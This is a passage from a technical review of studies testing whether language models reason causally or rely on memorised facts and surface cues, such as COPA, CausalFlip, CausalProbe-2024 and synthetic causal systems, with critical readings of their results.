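Under the rule in the last column, more of one thing leads to more of another and less leads to less. The rule nearly matched BERT on changes to things in the paragraph, although it uses no information about the process. It failed on irrelevant changes, but these contain a different cue. Tandon and colleagues took them from paragraphs on other topics, such as a paragraph on wildfires for a question about ocean erosion. BERT could probably spot many of them because their subject didn't match the question's.

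Tandon and colleagues concluded that BERT already had some knowledge of causes and effects. That knowledge could explain part of the score it got without the paragraph, but so could cues in the wording. A partial-input baseline can tell these two explanations apart only if the names are meaningless. Hiding the change would also help. *What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues, 2020) did this with a baseline that was given only the effect.

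A high score on partial input shows that a model can succeed without the missing part, but models given the whole question may still use it.

### Paired questions with opposite answers

The 2019 paper on COPA introduced Balanced COPA, which makes the cues useless by pairing each original question with a mirrored one that has the same choices but the opposite answer. In one original question, a stain came out of a shirt, and the right explanation is "I bleached the shirt", not "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored question, the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is right. A model that looks only at the choices picks the same one both times, so it gets exactly one question in each pair right.

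The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the original or the balanced questions, then tested both models on 500 original questions. They called 190 of the test questions "easy" because the model that saw only the choices answered them correctly in all three of its training runs.

| Model and training questions | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
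| BERT, balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT evidently used the cues when they were available, since its 12-point advantage on easy questions disappeared after balanced training. But its overall accuracy fell by only two points, so it could do most of the task without them. The balanced set was twice as large as the original, which might have helped remove the advantage, but training on half of it, the same amount of data as the original, still cut the advantage to four points.

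Pairing does not stop a model from using memory, because knowing that bleach removes stains is enough to answer both shirt questions. Kasetty and colleagues' matched pair is a stricter test, because only the stated graph determines the answer.

### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests whether models answer by matching words. It pairs similarly worded questions that have different answers, then puts one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would be wrong every time.

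Each pair of questions is about three events. One set consists of umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season, which causes the other two. The first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second is whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both, and the answer is yes.

If every set followed this pattern, the answer to the first kind of question would always be no. Wang and colleagues therefore made an equal number of pairs with the answers reversed. One example uses typing practice, typing speed and "city budget week", where practice does increase speed and the budget has nothing to do with either. They also worded half the items as questions and half as statements to judge. The benchmark has three parts of 1,000 test questions each, based on common causes (confounders), chains and common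 effects (colliders).

They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta:

- The first had no training on CausalFlip.
- The second trained on questions and yes-or-no answers only.
- The third also trained on written reasoning steps that led to each answer.
- The fourth started with the same steps, but the training gradually stopped scoring the model on them, beginning with the earliest words. Wang and colleagues call this implicit causal reasoning.

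For the last two, they also repeated the training with a fixed block of irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. The accuracy on test questions was:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.529 | 0.612 | 0.629 |
| Answers only | 0.524 | 0.639 | 0.655 |
| Written reasoning | 0.892 | 0.690 | 0.856 |
| Written reasoning, irrelevant prefix | 0.699 | 0.547 | 0.710 |
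| Implicit reasoning | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.849 |
| Implicit reasoning, irrelevant prefix | 0.769 | 0.692 | 0.768 |

The results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that scores were low after answer-only training because the model relied on word patterns instead of causal structure. A model that copied every answer from the paired training question would score zero, not 0.52. If it copied on a share m of the questions and kept its original accuracy b on the rest, it would score (1 − m) × b. Copying on a fifth of the chain questions would have lowered the score from 0.612 to 0.49, but it rose to 0.639. On the confounder questions, the score fell by only five answers in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

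Some copying is still possible if the training also taught the model something useful. For example, if the model copied on a fifth of the chain questions and its accuracy on the rest had risen to 80%, it would score 0.64, which is what it scored. But the simplest explanation is that answer-only training changed very little. Wang and colleagues found the same with IBM's PowerMoE-3B, whose scores started between 0.51 and 0.53 and fell by at most about one point. They took this as further evidence of reliance on word patterns, but the differences are again within the range of chance. A comparison group trained on entirely different events would show whether seeing the paired question does any harm.

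The gains from written reasoning are much too large to be chance, but they are hard to interpret because the reasoning steps reveal the causal structure of events that appear again in the test. For a question like the one about umbrella sales, the steps include the information that there is no directed path between the first two events and that adjusting for the third "closes the backdoor" between them. A model that remembers this has already learned most of what it needs for the question about the monsoon. Applying this to a different question takes some inference, but the model may not have become any better at judging new events. Testing it on events that never appeared in training would show whether it had.

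The questions never state a causal graph, so the benchmark doesn't separate inference from memory either. Anyone who knows that practice improves typing can answer the typing question from memory. The choice of events may also leave a cue. "City budget week" plainly doesn't belong with typing practice and typing speed. If the other reversed sets are similar, a model could answer correctly from the question type and whether one event is out of place, without working out what causes what.

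The irrelevant text lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points after training with written reasoning and 9 points after implicit training. Wang and colleagues conclude that implicit training makes a model less dependent on surface patterns. But implicit training removes the earliest words first, and here those were the irrelevant ones. Accuracy may have fallen less simply because the model spent less of its training learning to reproduce them.

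### The order of events in a story

People often mention causes before effects, so the order of mention is a useful clue in ordinary text. But a model may wrongly assume that the cause is whatever the text mentions first, or whatever happened first. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, isolated the second mistake by training Llama 2 models on statements about which of two events happened first, while varying which one the sentence mentioned first. The models then inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Larger models made this mistake more often, though further training could correct it.

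In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which short stories mention events. They had a language model write stories about chains of 4 to 20 events, some told from first cause to last effect and others backwards. In one backward story, a charity fundraiser succeeded because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. They then asked whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly.

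GPT-4o did very well on forward stories but much worse on backward ones, especially long ones. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference. It did better when the researchers asked it to list the whole causal chain first, then had a program read the answers off the list. On backward stories, this was about 50% more accurate than the other methods, and just as accurate as on forward stories. GPT-4o could therefore read the backward stories, but it didn't use that ability when it answered directly. When the researchers gave it both the story and its own list, the improvement disappeared.

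Yamin and colleagues also varied whether the story agreed with the model's existing knowledge, to test for reliance on remembered facts rather than surface cues. They told all of these stories forwards so that order would not affect the results. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. A model that relies on ordinary knowledge will answer that the job did not make her happier.

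For a more realistic test, they took chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. They counted a relation as a conflict if the model had said, before seeing the story, that such an effect would be unusual. One example is a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Story and relation | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Chain listed first |
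|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

These drops are far larger than GPT-4o's lexical gaps on CLadder, where the questions give the probabilities in numbers. But some of the errors on the web sentences may have been reasonable. One story joins a sentence about accidents in mines and factories to another about accidents as the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34, and a careful reader could doubt that these are the same accidents.

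Listing the chain also gave the model extra help. The CauseNet prompt said that all the events formed a single chain, with each event causing all the later ones. The model only had to put them in order, and it could no longer answer that an implausible pair was unrelated. When Yamin and colleagues used CauseNet graphs with branches instead of chains, listing the graph first made no significant difference. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from the prompt rather than from better reasoning.

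GPT-5 Thinking, the newest model Yamin and colleagues tested, no longer did worse on backward stories than on forward ones, and it handled stories that contradicted ordinary knowledge much better than older models did. It made a few mistakes on forward stories, where some older models made almost none. Yamin and colleagues took this as a sign that it was reasoning instead of relying on order of mention. The mistakes alone are weak evidence, since any unreliable method would produce them. The equal performance in both directions is much better evidence, because a model that relied on order would do worse on backward stories.

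## Checking whether the answer was in the training text

Testers who rename variables or remove surface cues have to use a model's answers to infer what it has memorised. Others look for the memorised material directly, by asking the model to reproduce a dataset or by searching its training text. Any contamination they find may include the test itself or only the facts that answer it.

### Asking a model to complete the test

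Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, given the names of two variables from the Tübingen pairs, picked the cause correctly 96% of the time. They also checked whether the model had memorised the dataset. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), they gave the model the first columns of a row, including the row number and variable names, and asked it to fill in the rest. GPT-4 reproduced 61% of the missing cells and 25% of the rows without an error. GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% and 19%.

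Nobody could work out a whole row of someone else's table by reasoning, so the table was almost certainly in the training text. The 61% is harder to interpret because some cells may be easy to guess, for example if many rows share the same value.

The test does not show that GPT-4 used the table to answer the causal questions. If it had remembered the answers for the 25% of rows it could reproduce and guessed the rest, it would have scored 62.5%. Remembering the answers for 61% of the pairs would have raised that score to only about 80%. Unless GPT-4 had memorised much more of the table than it could reproduce on request, it must have had another source for many of its answers. That source could have been ordinary text about altitude and temperature, which a recovery test does not detect.

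Errors in the dataset would allow a sharper test of memorisation. Zečević and colleagues point out that the makers of the Tübingen pairs do not guarantee that every answer is correct. A model that had memorised the answers would repeat any mistakes, whereas a model relying on general knowledge would often answer differently.

### Recovering whole causal graphs

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, extended the recovery test to causal graphs. They used well-known graphs from BNLearn, a public collection, and tested models such as GPT-4. In one version the prompt contained only the graph's name, and in another it also listed the variables. These are some of the F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction:

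| Graph | Variables, from the name | Arrows, from the name | Arrows, from the name and variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Insurance | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The score of 0.97 for Alarm is strong evidence of memorisation, because the graph has 37 variables and its name reveals almost nothing about them. The scores in the last column are much weaker evidence, because drawing arrows between listed variables is the causal discovery task itself, and anyone with some medical knowledge could draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer without having seen the graph. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless treat high scores in that column as a sign of memorisation.

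A low score can also mislead. The model apparently could not produce any of Asia's arrows from the name alone, but *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did so almost perfectly when the prompt called the graph the "ASIA" Bayesian network. It left out only a variable that combines two diseases. Its list included an arrow to tuberculosis from "Asia", a variable that stands for a visit to Asia, and that arrow would be odd to infer from the name. GPT-5-nano showed little or no memory of the other graphs in that study.

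*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar test. When a model received only the variables' names, it reproduced the Asia graph without a mistake but made an average of 43.8 errors on Alarm. The paper takes the high error counts as strong evidence that the model normally relies on "genuine relational reasoning" about the full descriptions. The errors are good evidence that the model had not memorised the larger graphs as wholes. But full descriptions also give a model more cues for recalling facts, so its better results with them could come from remembering one relation at a time.

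Srivastava and colleagues also collected four graphs that experts published after 2021. On these graphs, the recovery scores were close to zero in most tests, and models did worse at discovering the arrows. One questioning method scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables. Memory of Asia probably explains part of the difference. The Alzheimer's graph may also be harder, because its five experts disagreed considerably and it kept every arrow that at least two of them had proposed.

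The scores of zero are also hard to trust. When the prompt gave the name of the Alzheimer's graph and all its variables, the model scored 0.00 for the arrows, although the other method of questioning recovered about half of them. The model may have declined to answer about an unfamiliar dataset. Comparing GPT-4-Turbo with earlier models is a more useful check. It came out after the graphs and might have been trained on them, but it scored about the same as the earlier models.

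Researchers still use recovery tests. In November 2026, *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* asked a model to list the variables in each dataset, given the dataset's name and the title of the paper that introduced it. The paper acknowledges that a model that fails this test could still have read about the causal relations elsewhere.

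### Counting causal statements

Finding those other statements requires access to the training text, which most companies do not release. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) used two models whose makers released theirs. OLMo-7b-Instruct was trained on Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens, and BLOOM-7b1 on ROOTS, a multilingual collection.

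They searched for each relation in 21 wordings, such as "X causes Y", "X leads to Y" and "Y is a result of X". They did the same for incorrect relations, most of which swapped cause and effect. The relations came from six published causal graphs and from two large databases, ConceptNet and CauseNet:

| Source of the relations | Correct, Dolma | Incorrect, Dolma | Correct, ROOTS | Incorrect, ROOTS |
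|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six causal graphs | 28,812 | 1,127 | 814 | 118 |
| ConceptNet | 41,407 | 3,410 | 1,176 | 131 |
| CauseNet | 949,427 | 107,070 | 24,591 | 4,236 |

On average, correct statements were about 12 times as common as incorrect ones. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in Dolma, while "lung cancer causes smoking" appeared 99 times. Some of the 99 may not be false claims, because a search that ignores punctuation could also match a heading such as "Lung cancer causes: smoking". Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with a looser search, which returned a passage explaining that "the causes of lung cancer can be smoking".

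They then grouped the relations by frequency and calculated the models' average score in each group. The models generally scored higher on more frequent relations. For OLMo, the rank correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.90 on the six graphs, 0.83 on ConceptNet and 0.97 on CauseNet. Rank correlation is 1 when the score always rises with frequency, however unevenly. The ordinary correlation, which is 1 only when the rise follows a straight line, was only 0.80, 0.51 and 0.32, respectively.

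These figures are less precise than they look, because each correlation uses only a handful of intervals, and averaging within the intervals hides the differences between individual relations. BLOOM's results add little, because it had a rank correlation of 0.81 on CauseNet but answered only 51% of the questions correctly when given three worked examples, and guessing would score 50%.

Feng and colleagues also asked a model about each correct relation ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as a measure of its confidence. Confidence tended to be lower for relations with a higher ratio of reversed statements to correct ones. That could explain why a model sometimes gets a relation wrong even though its training text states it correctly many times.

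### Why invented relations are better evidence

A correlation between the natural counts and a model's accuracy doesn't by itself show that seeing more statements of a relation makes the model more accurate, because both might depend on how well known the relation is. A well-known relation, such as the one between smoking and cancer, appears often in text. It is also likely to have familiar variable names, an undisputed answer and many explanations in words that the search doesn't cover, any of which could raise accuracy.

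Feng and colleagues tested whether the number of statements matters by varying it themselves. They used 100 invented relations between things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", which the original text never mentioned. They took 100,000 documents from Dolma, inserted statements of each relation between the sentences, and trained OLMo further on the result. They repeated this with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 statements per relation.

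Accuracy rose at every step, and its ordinary correlation with the number of statements was 0.97. The researchers set that number themselves, so it did not depend on how well known a relation was, and no other text explained how blaonge works. The experiment therefore supports the claim, only suggested by the natural counts, that repetition itself makes a model more likely to give the stated answer.

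In a second experiment, every correct relation appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers added between 0 and 1,000 statements that reversed or denied it. Confidence in the correct relation fell with each increase in denials. It also fell as reversals increased, except at one step, where it rose.

The size of these effects probably does not carry over to ordinary training. Feng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on a model that had already finished its main training. At the highest level, they inserted 100,000 statements into 100,000 documents, whereas Dolma's 13,652 statements about smoking are spread over three trillion tokens. The experiment also had only four levels, so it can't show how many repetitions a model needs.

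How often a relation was repeated in the training text did not completely determine the models' answers. Feng and colleagues took 100 relations from ConceptNet and added short descriptions of situations that made each one less likely to hold. For instance, soaking in a hot spring is relaxing, but not if the water is painfully hot. With these descriptions, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers fell from 87% to 35%, and OLMo's from 90% to 62%. Both models must have used the descriptions as well as what they remembered.

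### Sentences that the models had seen

Another experiment found no benefit from having seen the text in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether seven models could tell if a sentence from a PubMed medical abstract stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Some of the sentences were in the Pile, a public collection of text on which six of the models had trained, and the others came from abstracts published after 2024.

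For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In another test, the models showed no preference for an original sentence over paraphrases of it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure to examples would not have helped.

But the models could barely do the task. Their overall accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. A model that always answered "no relationship" would have scored about 42%, because 598 of the 1,434 original sentences belonged to that class. This floor effect could hide any benefit of having read the sentences before.

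Memory is also of little help in this task. To classify "the drug may reduce pain", a model has to notice the word "may". Knowing whether the drug works doesn't help, and neither does having read the sentence, since the abstract doesn't include a label. The researchers also didn't establish that the models remembered the sentences. They cite earlier findings that reliable memorisation takes more than 100 exact repetitions, and an abstract may have appeared only once.

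Their null result shows that merely having the sentences in the training text did not make small models from 2023 or earlier better at classifying causal language. It therefore doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, who showed a model the answer up to 1,000 times and then asked it whether one thing causes another.

### Questions from later news

If the training text isn't available, testers can write questions about events that happened after the model's training ended. Chi and colleagues did this with CausalProbe-2024, a set of 3,461 questions based on BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

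The questions came in three versions. The easy version asked for the correct cause or effect, and the hard version added false cause-and-effect pairs as distractors. In the third version, between one and four answers could be correct. Chi and colleagues compared the first two with three earlier benchmarks. The scores for direct answers, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
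|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (text from before 2011) | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE (text from before 2020) | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet (written by ChatGPT) | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe-2024, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe-2024, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

They attributed the lower scores to how recent the articles were and concluded that the models mainly retrieved causal knowledge from training. They also wrote that scores fell steadily from older to newer benchmarks, but three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

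The benchmarks differ in more than age. COPA offers two choices, so guessing scores 50%. If CausalProbe questions have four choices, guessing scores 25%, and LLaMA 2 would get about 75.2% on COPA and 61.6% on CausalProbe by knowing roughly half the answers to each and guessing the rest. The hard version of CausalProbe also has deliberately misleading choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models being tested, wrote the questions for both versions, so any mistakes in its answer key would lower the scores of models that answered correctly.

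New articles can also restate old facts. A report on a flood in January 2024 describes a new event, but a model trained on reports of earlier floods has already learned that heavy rain can close roads. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may have covered similar events. The models could therefore still have answered correctly from memory. A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that a fact was missing from memory, since each question came with a background passage.

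To confirm that the articles were new to the models, Chi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least expected words in a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) explains that text a model hasn't seen is more likely to contain words to which the model gives a low probability, meaning high surprise. Chi and colleagues instead took lower surprise as a sign that a text was new. On LLaMA 3, the surprise for the least expected tenth of the words was 9.03 for the easy version and 16.64 for COPA, so COPA would look less familiar by the original method. The difference may only reflect the style and length of the texts, so the publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were new.

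A fairer comparison would use questions of the same kind, written in the same way, about events before and after the end of training. According to Feng and colleagues, Romanou and others came close to this in 2023 and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between real events after January 2022 than on earlier ones. But the later events might be harder to explain. Experiments with unpublished results would provide a stricter control than news, at least until the results come out. CausalProbe-2024 no longer works as a test of unseen text, because current models may well have trained on articles from 2024.

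### Tracing an answer to documents

Searching the training text for an answer can show that a model might have read it, but not that the text affected what the model wrote. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how an answer's probability would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. They did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

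Retraining a model for every document would be impossible, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(x) is the model's error on document x, and ∇f and ∇L(x) are their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. H is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely. In a check on a smaller training set, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing documents at random.

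Ruis and colleagues ranked five million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain, and the reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope between two points. They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
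|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual reasoning steps in documents outside the 500 most influential, so the answers were not simply missing from the documents. The influential documents often explained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

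If causal questions work like mathematical ones, this is evidence against the strict version of the causal parrots conjecture, which holds that every right answer comes from a stored fact. Ruis and colleagues did not test causal questions. They also examined only a small sample of the training text and ignored later training on instructions. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, although the researchers consider that unlikely for simple sums.

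Researchers can now do this kind of work on stronger models. *Olmo 3* (2025) released a family of models with all their training data, including a reasoning model whose written steps anyone can trace back to that data. Studies of open models have already traced other kinds of answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases from OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions against its training text, and found more matches in the explanations than in the final decisions. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo models for documents that might explain the models' stated confidence.

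### From recalling a relation to predicting an action

Most of this evidence concerns whether a model knows that one thing causes another, which Kasetty and colleagues distinguish from predicting what an intervention will do. For instance, if someone holds tar fixed in the chain from smoking through tar to cancer, smoking no longer affects cancer in that chain, so Dolma's 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer all support the wrong answer. In such cases, finding the fact in the training text is a reason to expect the model to fail.

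A search for memorised answers about interventions would also need different wordings. None of the 21 wordings that Feng and colleagues used describes an action and its result, as this sentence does: "after the city banned smoking in bars, fewer people had heart attacks". A model could have read that sentence in training and answered a question about the ban from memory, but the count for "smoking causes heart attacks" would not include that sentence.

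Open training data would let testers measure how much memory interferes with causal reasoning. A tester could choose relations that occur 10, 1,000 or 100,000 times in the training text, put each into a stated causal graph, and ask about an intervention that removes it. If errors became more common as the counts rose, the remembered relation would probably be overriding the graph. The test should also include interventions that leave the relation in place.

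## Models trained on causal systems whose data are fully known

Researchers can invent causal systems, generate every sentence about them with a program and train a model on nothing else. They then know exactly which answers the model has never seen, and when it gets one of those right, it can't be repeating a memorised fact. Searching an existing training set is less reliable, because a search of trillions of tokens can miss a fact that appears in unexpected words.

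Training a model on fully known data is the strongest control on memory, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the program that generates the text can leave regular patterns in it. The control is also complete only for a model trained from scratch. When researchers fine-tune an existing language model on an invented world, the facts about that world are new to the model, but it may have already learned methods for reasoning about causes.

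### A network that learned 59,049 systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch in this way. Each of their systems has four variables, and each variable follows the same kind of equation:

V_j = w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i + U_j, summing over i < j

Here w_jj is a constant, w_ij is the effect of an earlier variable on V_j, and U_j is random noise. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 between two variables means there is no arrow. The six possible arrows and four constants give ten weights, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems, and the researchers used all of them.

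They gave each system an arbitrary label of four letters, such as A R T Q. A program then wrote two types of string about it:

- A DATA string contains the label, up to two interventions, and values sampled from the system under those interventions, noise included.
- An INFERENCE string contains the label, one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the exact mean and standard deviation to expect for each variable.

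The INFERENCE answers belong to the top level of the ladder of causation. Suppose V₁ is 1 plus noise, V₂ is V₁ plus noise, and the observed values are V₁ = 1.2 and V₂ = 1.5. The noise in V₂ was therefore 0.3. If V₁ had been set to 3 and that noise had stayed the same, V₂ would have been 3.3. A solver that ignored the observations would answer 3.0.

The network learned by predicting the next token in about 1.2 million strings per round, for 300 rounds. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems it saw only DATA strings. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked it 10,000 questions of the INFERENCE type and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always gave the average answer:

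| | The other 58,049 systems | The 1,000 held-out systems |
|---|---|---|
| Samples under interventions in training | Yes | Yes |
| Worked answers in training | Yes | No |
| Average error in the mean, baseline | 2.340 | 2.237 |
| Average error in the mean, network | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The network did as well on the held-out systems, for which it had never seen an answer, as on the rest. An error of 0.016 is much smaller than the 0.1 steps between the numbers it could write. If the questions were spread evenly across the systems, only about 170 concerned the held-out ones, but the upper end of the published interval for that error is only 0.030.

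The causal hierarchy theorem implies that the DATA strings alone would not usually have been enough. The network also needed an assumption about the form of the systems, such as additive effects and additive noise. It could have learned this from the worked answers about the other systems, which all share that form.

The researchers withheld the answers for 1,000 systems, but the network saw worked answers to the same type of question for 98% of all the systems that the class allows. Each held-out system has 20 neighbours that differ from it in a single weight, and nearly all of those came with answers. The network still had to use the DATA strings to find out which weights an arbitrary label stood for, because nothing else connected the label to any neighbour.

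The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network learned a general method for this class and applied it to structures it had to discover from data, which is more than most tests of stated graphs require. It does not establish whether the network could handle a fifth variable, effects that multiply or a new type of question.

### Reading and changing the stored weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the ten weights could be read from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a string. They trained linear decoders, a simple kind of classifier, to predict the weights from these activations. They used 57,049 systems for training and 1,000 others for testing, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

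In the seventh of the network's 12 layers, the decoders got the constant for V₁ right in almost every system, the arrow from V₁ to V₂ in 76% and the constant for V₄ in 50%. The network must have used the correct constant for V₄ much more often than that, since an error of 1 in it would shift many of the predictions for V₄ by 1. It may have stored the constant in a form that a linear decoder cannot read, or computed it later in the string.

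A weight may be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network does, the researchers changed the activations in small steps until a decoder's output showed an arrow from V₁ to V₂ in a system that had none. In their worked example, the network's predictions then moved to the exact answers for a system with that arrow. This is much better evidence than decoding alone, because the question stayed the same and only the network's internal state changed.

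The edit in the example is puzzling because it took place in layer 3, where the published accuracy for that arrow is only 40%, barely better than guessing. A more flexible decoder might explain this, and Butkus (2025), in a summary of the study, mentions nonlinear decoders as well as linear ones. All the systems used for decoding came with worked answers, so the published accuracies don't show how well the decoders would work on the 1,000 systems that matter most for ruling out memorisation.

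### Fine-tuned models that struggled to form new chains

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about existing language models. A program creates a world with a known causal graph and Boolean mechanisms (rules such as "C happens if A happens and B does not") and turns the world's behaviour into text. The researchers fine-tune models on that text, then test them on simple prediction, questions about observations and questions about interventions.

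The models learned the individual mechanisms. They also handled a new distribution of cases if their training had included some cases from it. But they did poorly at combining mechanisms into new chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they had learned from one task to a related one. The paper concludes that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

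The type of system is one of three differences between the studies that could explain the contrast. In a linear system, the effect along a path is the product of its weights, but a Boolean rule can make the effect of A depend on B, so the links are harder to combine.

The amount and variety of training could matter too. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network trained on about 3,000 DATA strings for each system and had nothing else to learn. It also trained on the inference itself for 58,049 systems. *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) suggests that variety helps. Its transformers had to infer an unknown relationship from examples, recover the noise in one example and predict its outcome under a different input. Data variety was one of the main influences on their performance, along with network depth and self-attention, which combines information from different parts of the input.

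The most likely explanation, though, is that the two studies tested different kinds of novelty. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested a new pairing of a familiar type of question with a familiar class of system. The fine-tuned models failed tests that required new chains, new structures or a different task. When their training included examples from the new distribution, they succeeded, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network did.

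This also suggests that a model could fail despite storing every mechanism correctly, because it lacks a practised method for combining them. GPT-4o had a similar problem with Yamin and colleagues' backward stories. Decoding the stored mechanisms, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did, would help to show whether a language model lacks a causal model or has one that it fails to use.

A change to either experiment could test these explanations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte could withhold the worked answers for every system that contains the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ → V₄, instead of for a random selection of systems. If the error stayed near 0.016, their network would have done what the fine-tuned models could not. Researchers could also fine-tune models on thousands of Boolean worlds with worked answers, then give them a new world with data only.

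### Training on short chains and testing on larger graphs

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, withheld whole kinds of graph from training. They taught the rule of transitivity (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) directly, instead of providing data from which a model might infer it. Each training example listed the arrows of a small graph, asked whether one variable caused another and gave the answer.

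The model had 67 million parameters and was trained from scratch on about 175,000 examples. Every graph was a chain of three to six variables with random names. In one version of the training set, all the arrows pointed forward, while other versions also included arrows reversed at random, as in X → Y ← Z.

The tests used longer chains, sentences in shuffled order, and graphs with branches, which had about 1.4 arrows per variable. These are some of the accuracies, where guessing would score 0.50:

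| Model | Shuffled chains with reversals, 6 variables | The same, 9 variables | Branched, 5 variables | Branched, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on forward chains only | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on forward and reversed arrows | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

In forward chains such as "A causes B. B causes C", whatever the text mentions earlier causes whatever it mentions later, so a model can answer every question from the order of mention. This shortcut also works on longer forward chains. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the model trained only on forward chains generalised to longer ones but not to chains with reversed arrows or branches. Testing on longer chains alone is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned the rule.

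Mixing in reversed arrows makes the order of mention an unreliable cue. On any chain, a model could still succeed by checking that all the arrows between the two variables point the same way. That rule fails on branched graphs, where two variables may have several paths between them. On these graphs, the better model's score fell from 0.88 with five variables to 0.68 with 12. It had learned something that extends beyond its training graphs, but not a dependable procedure for following arrows. Some of its successes may also have come from pairs that a stated arrow connects directly, which don't require combining links.

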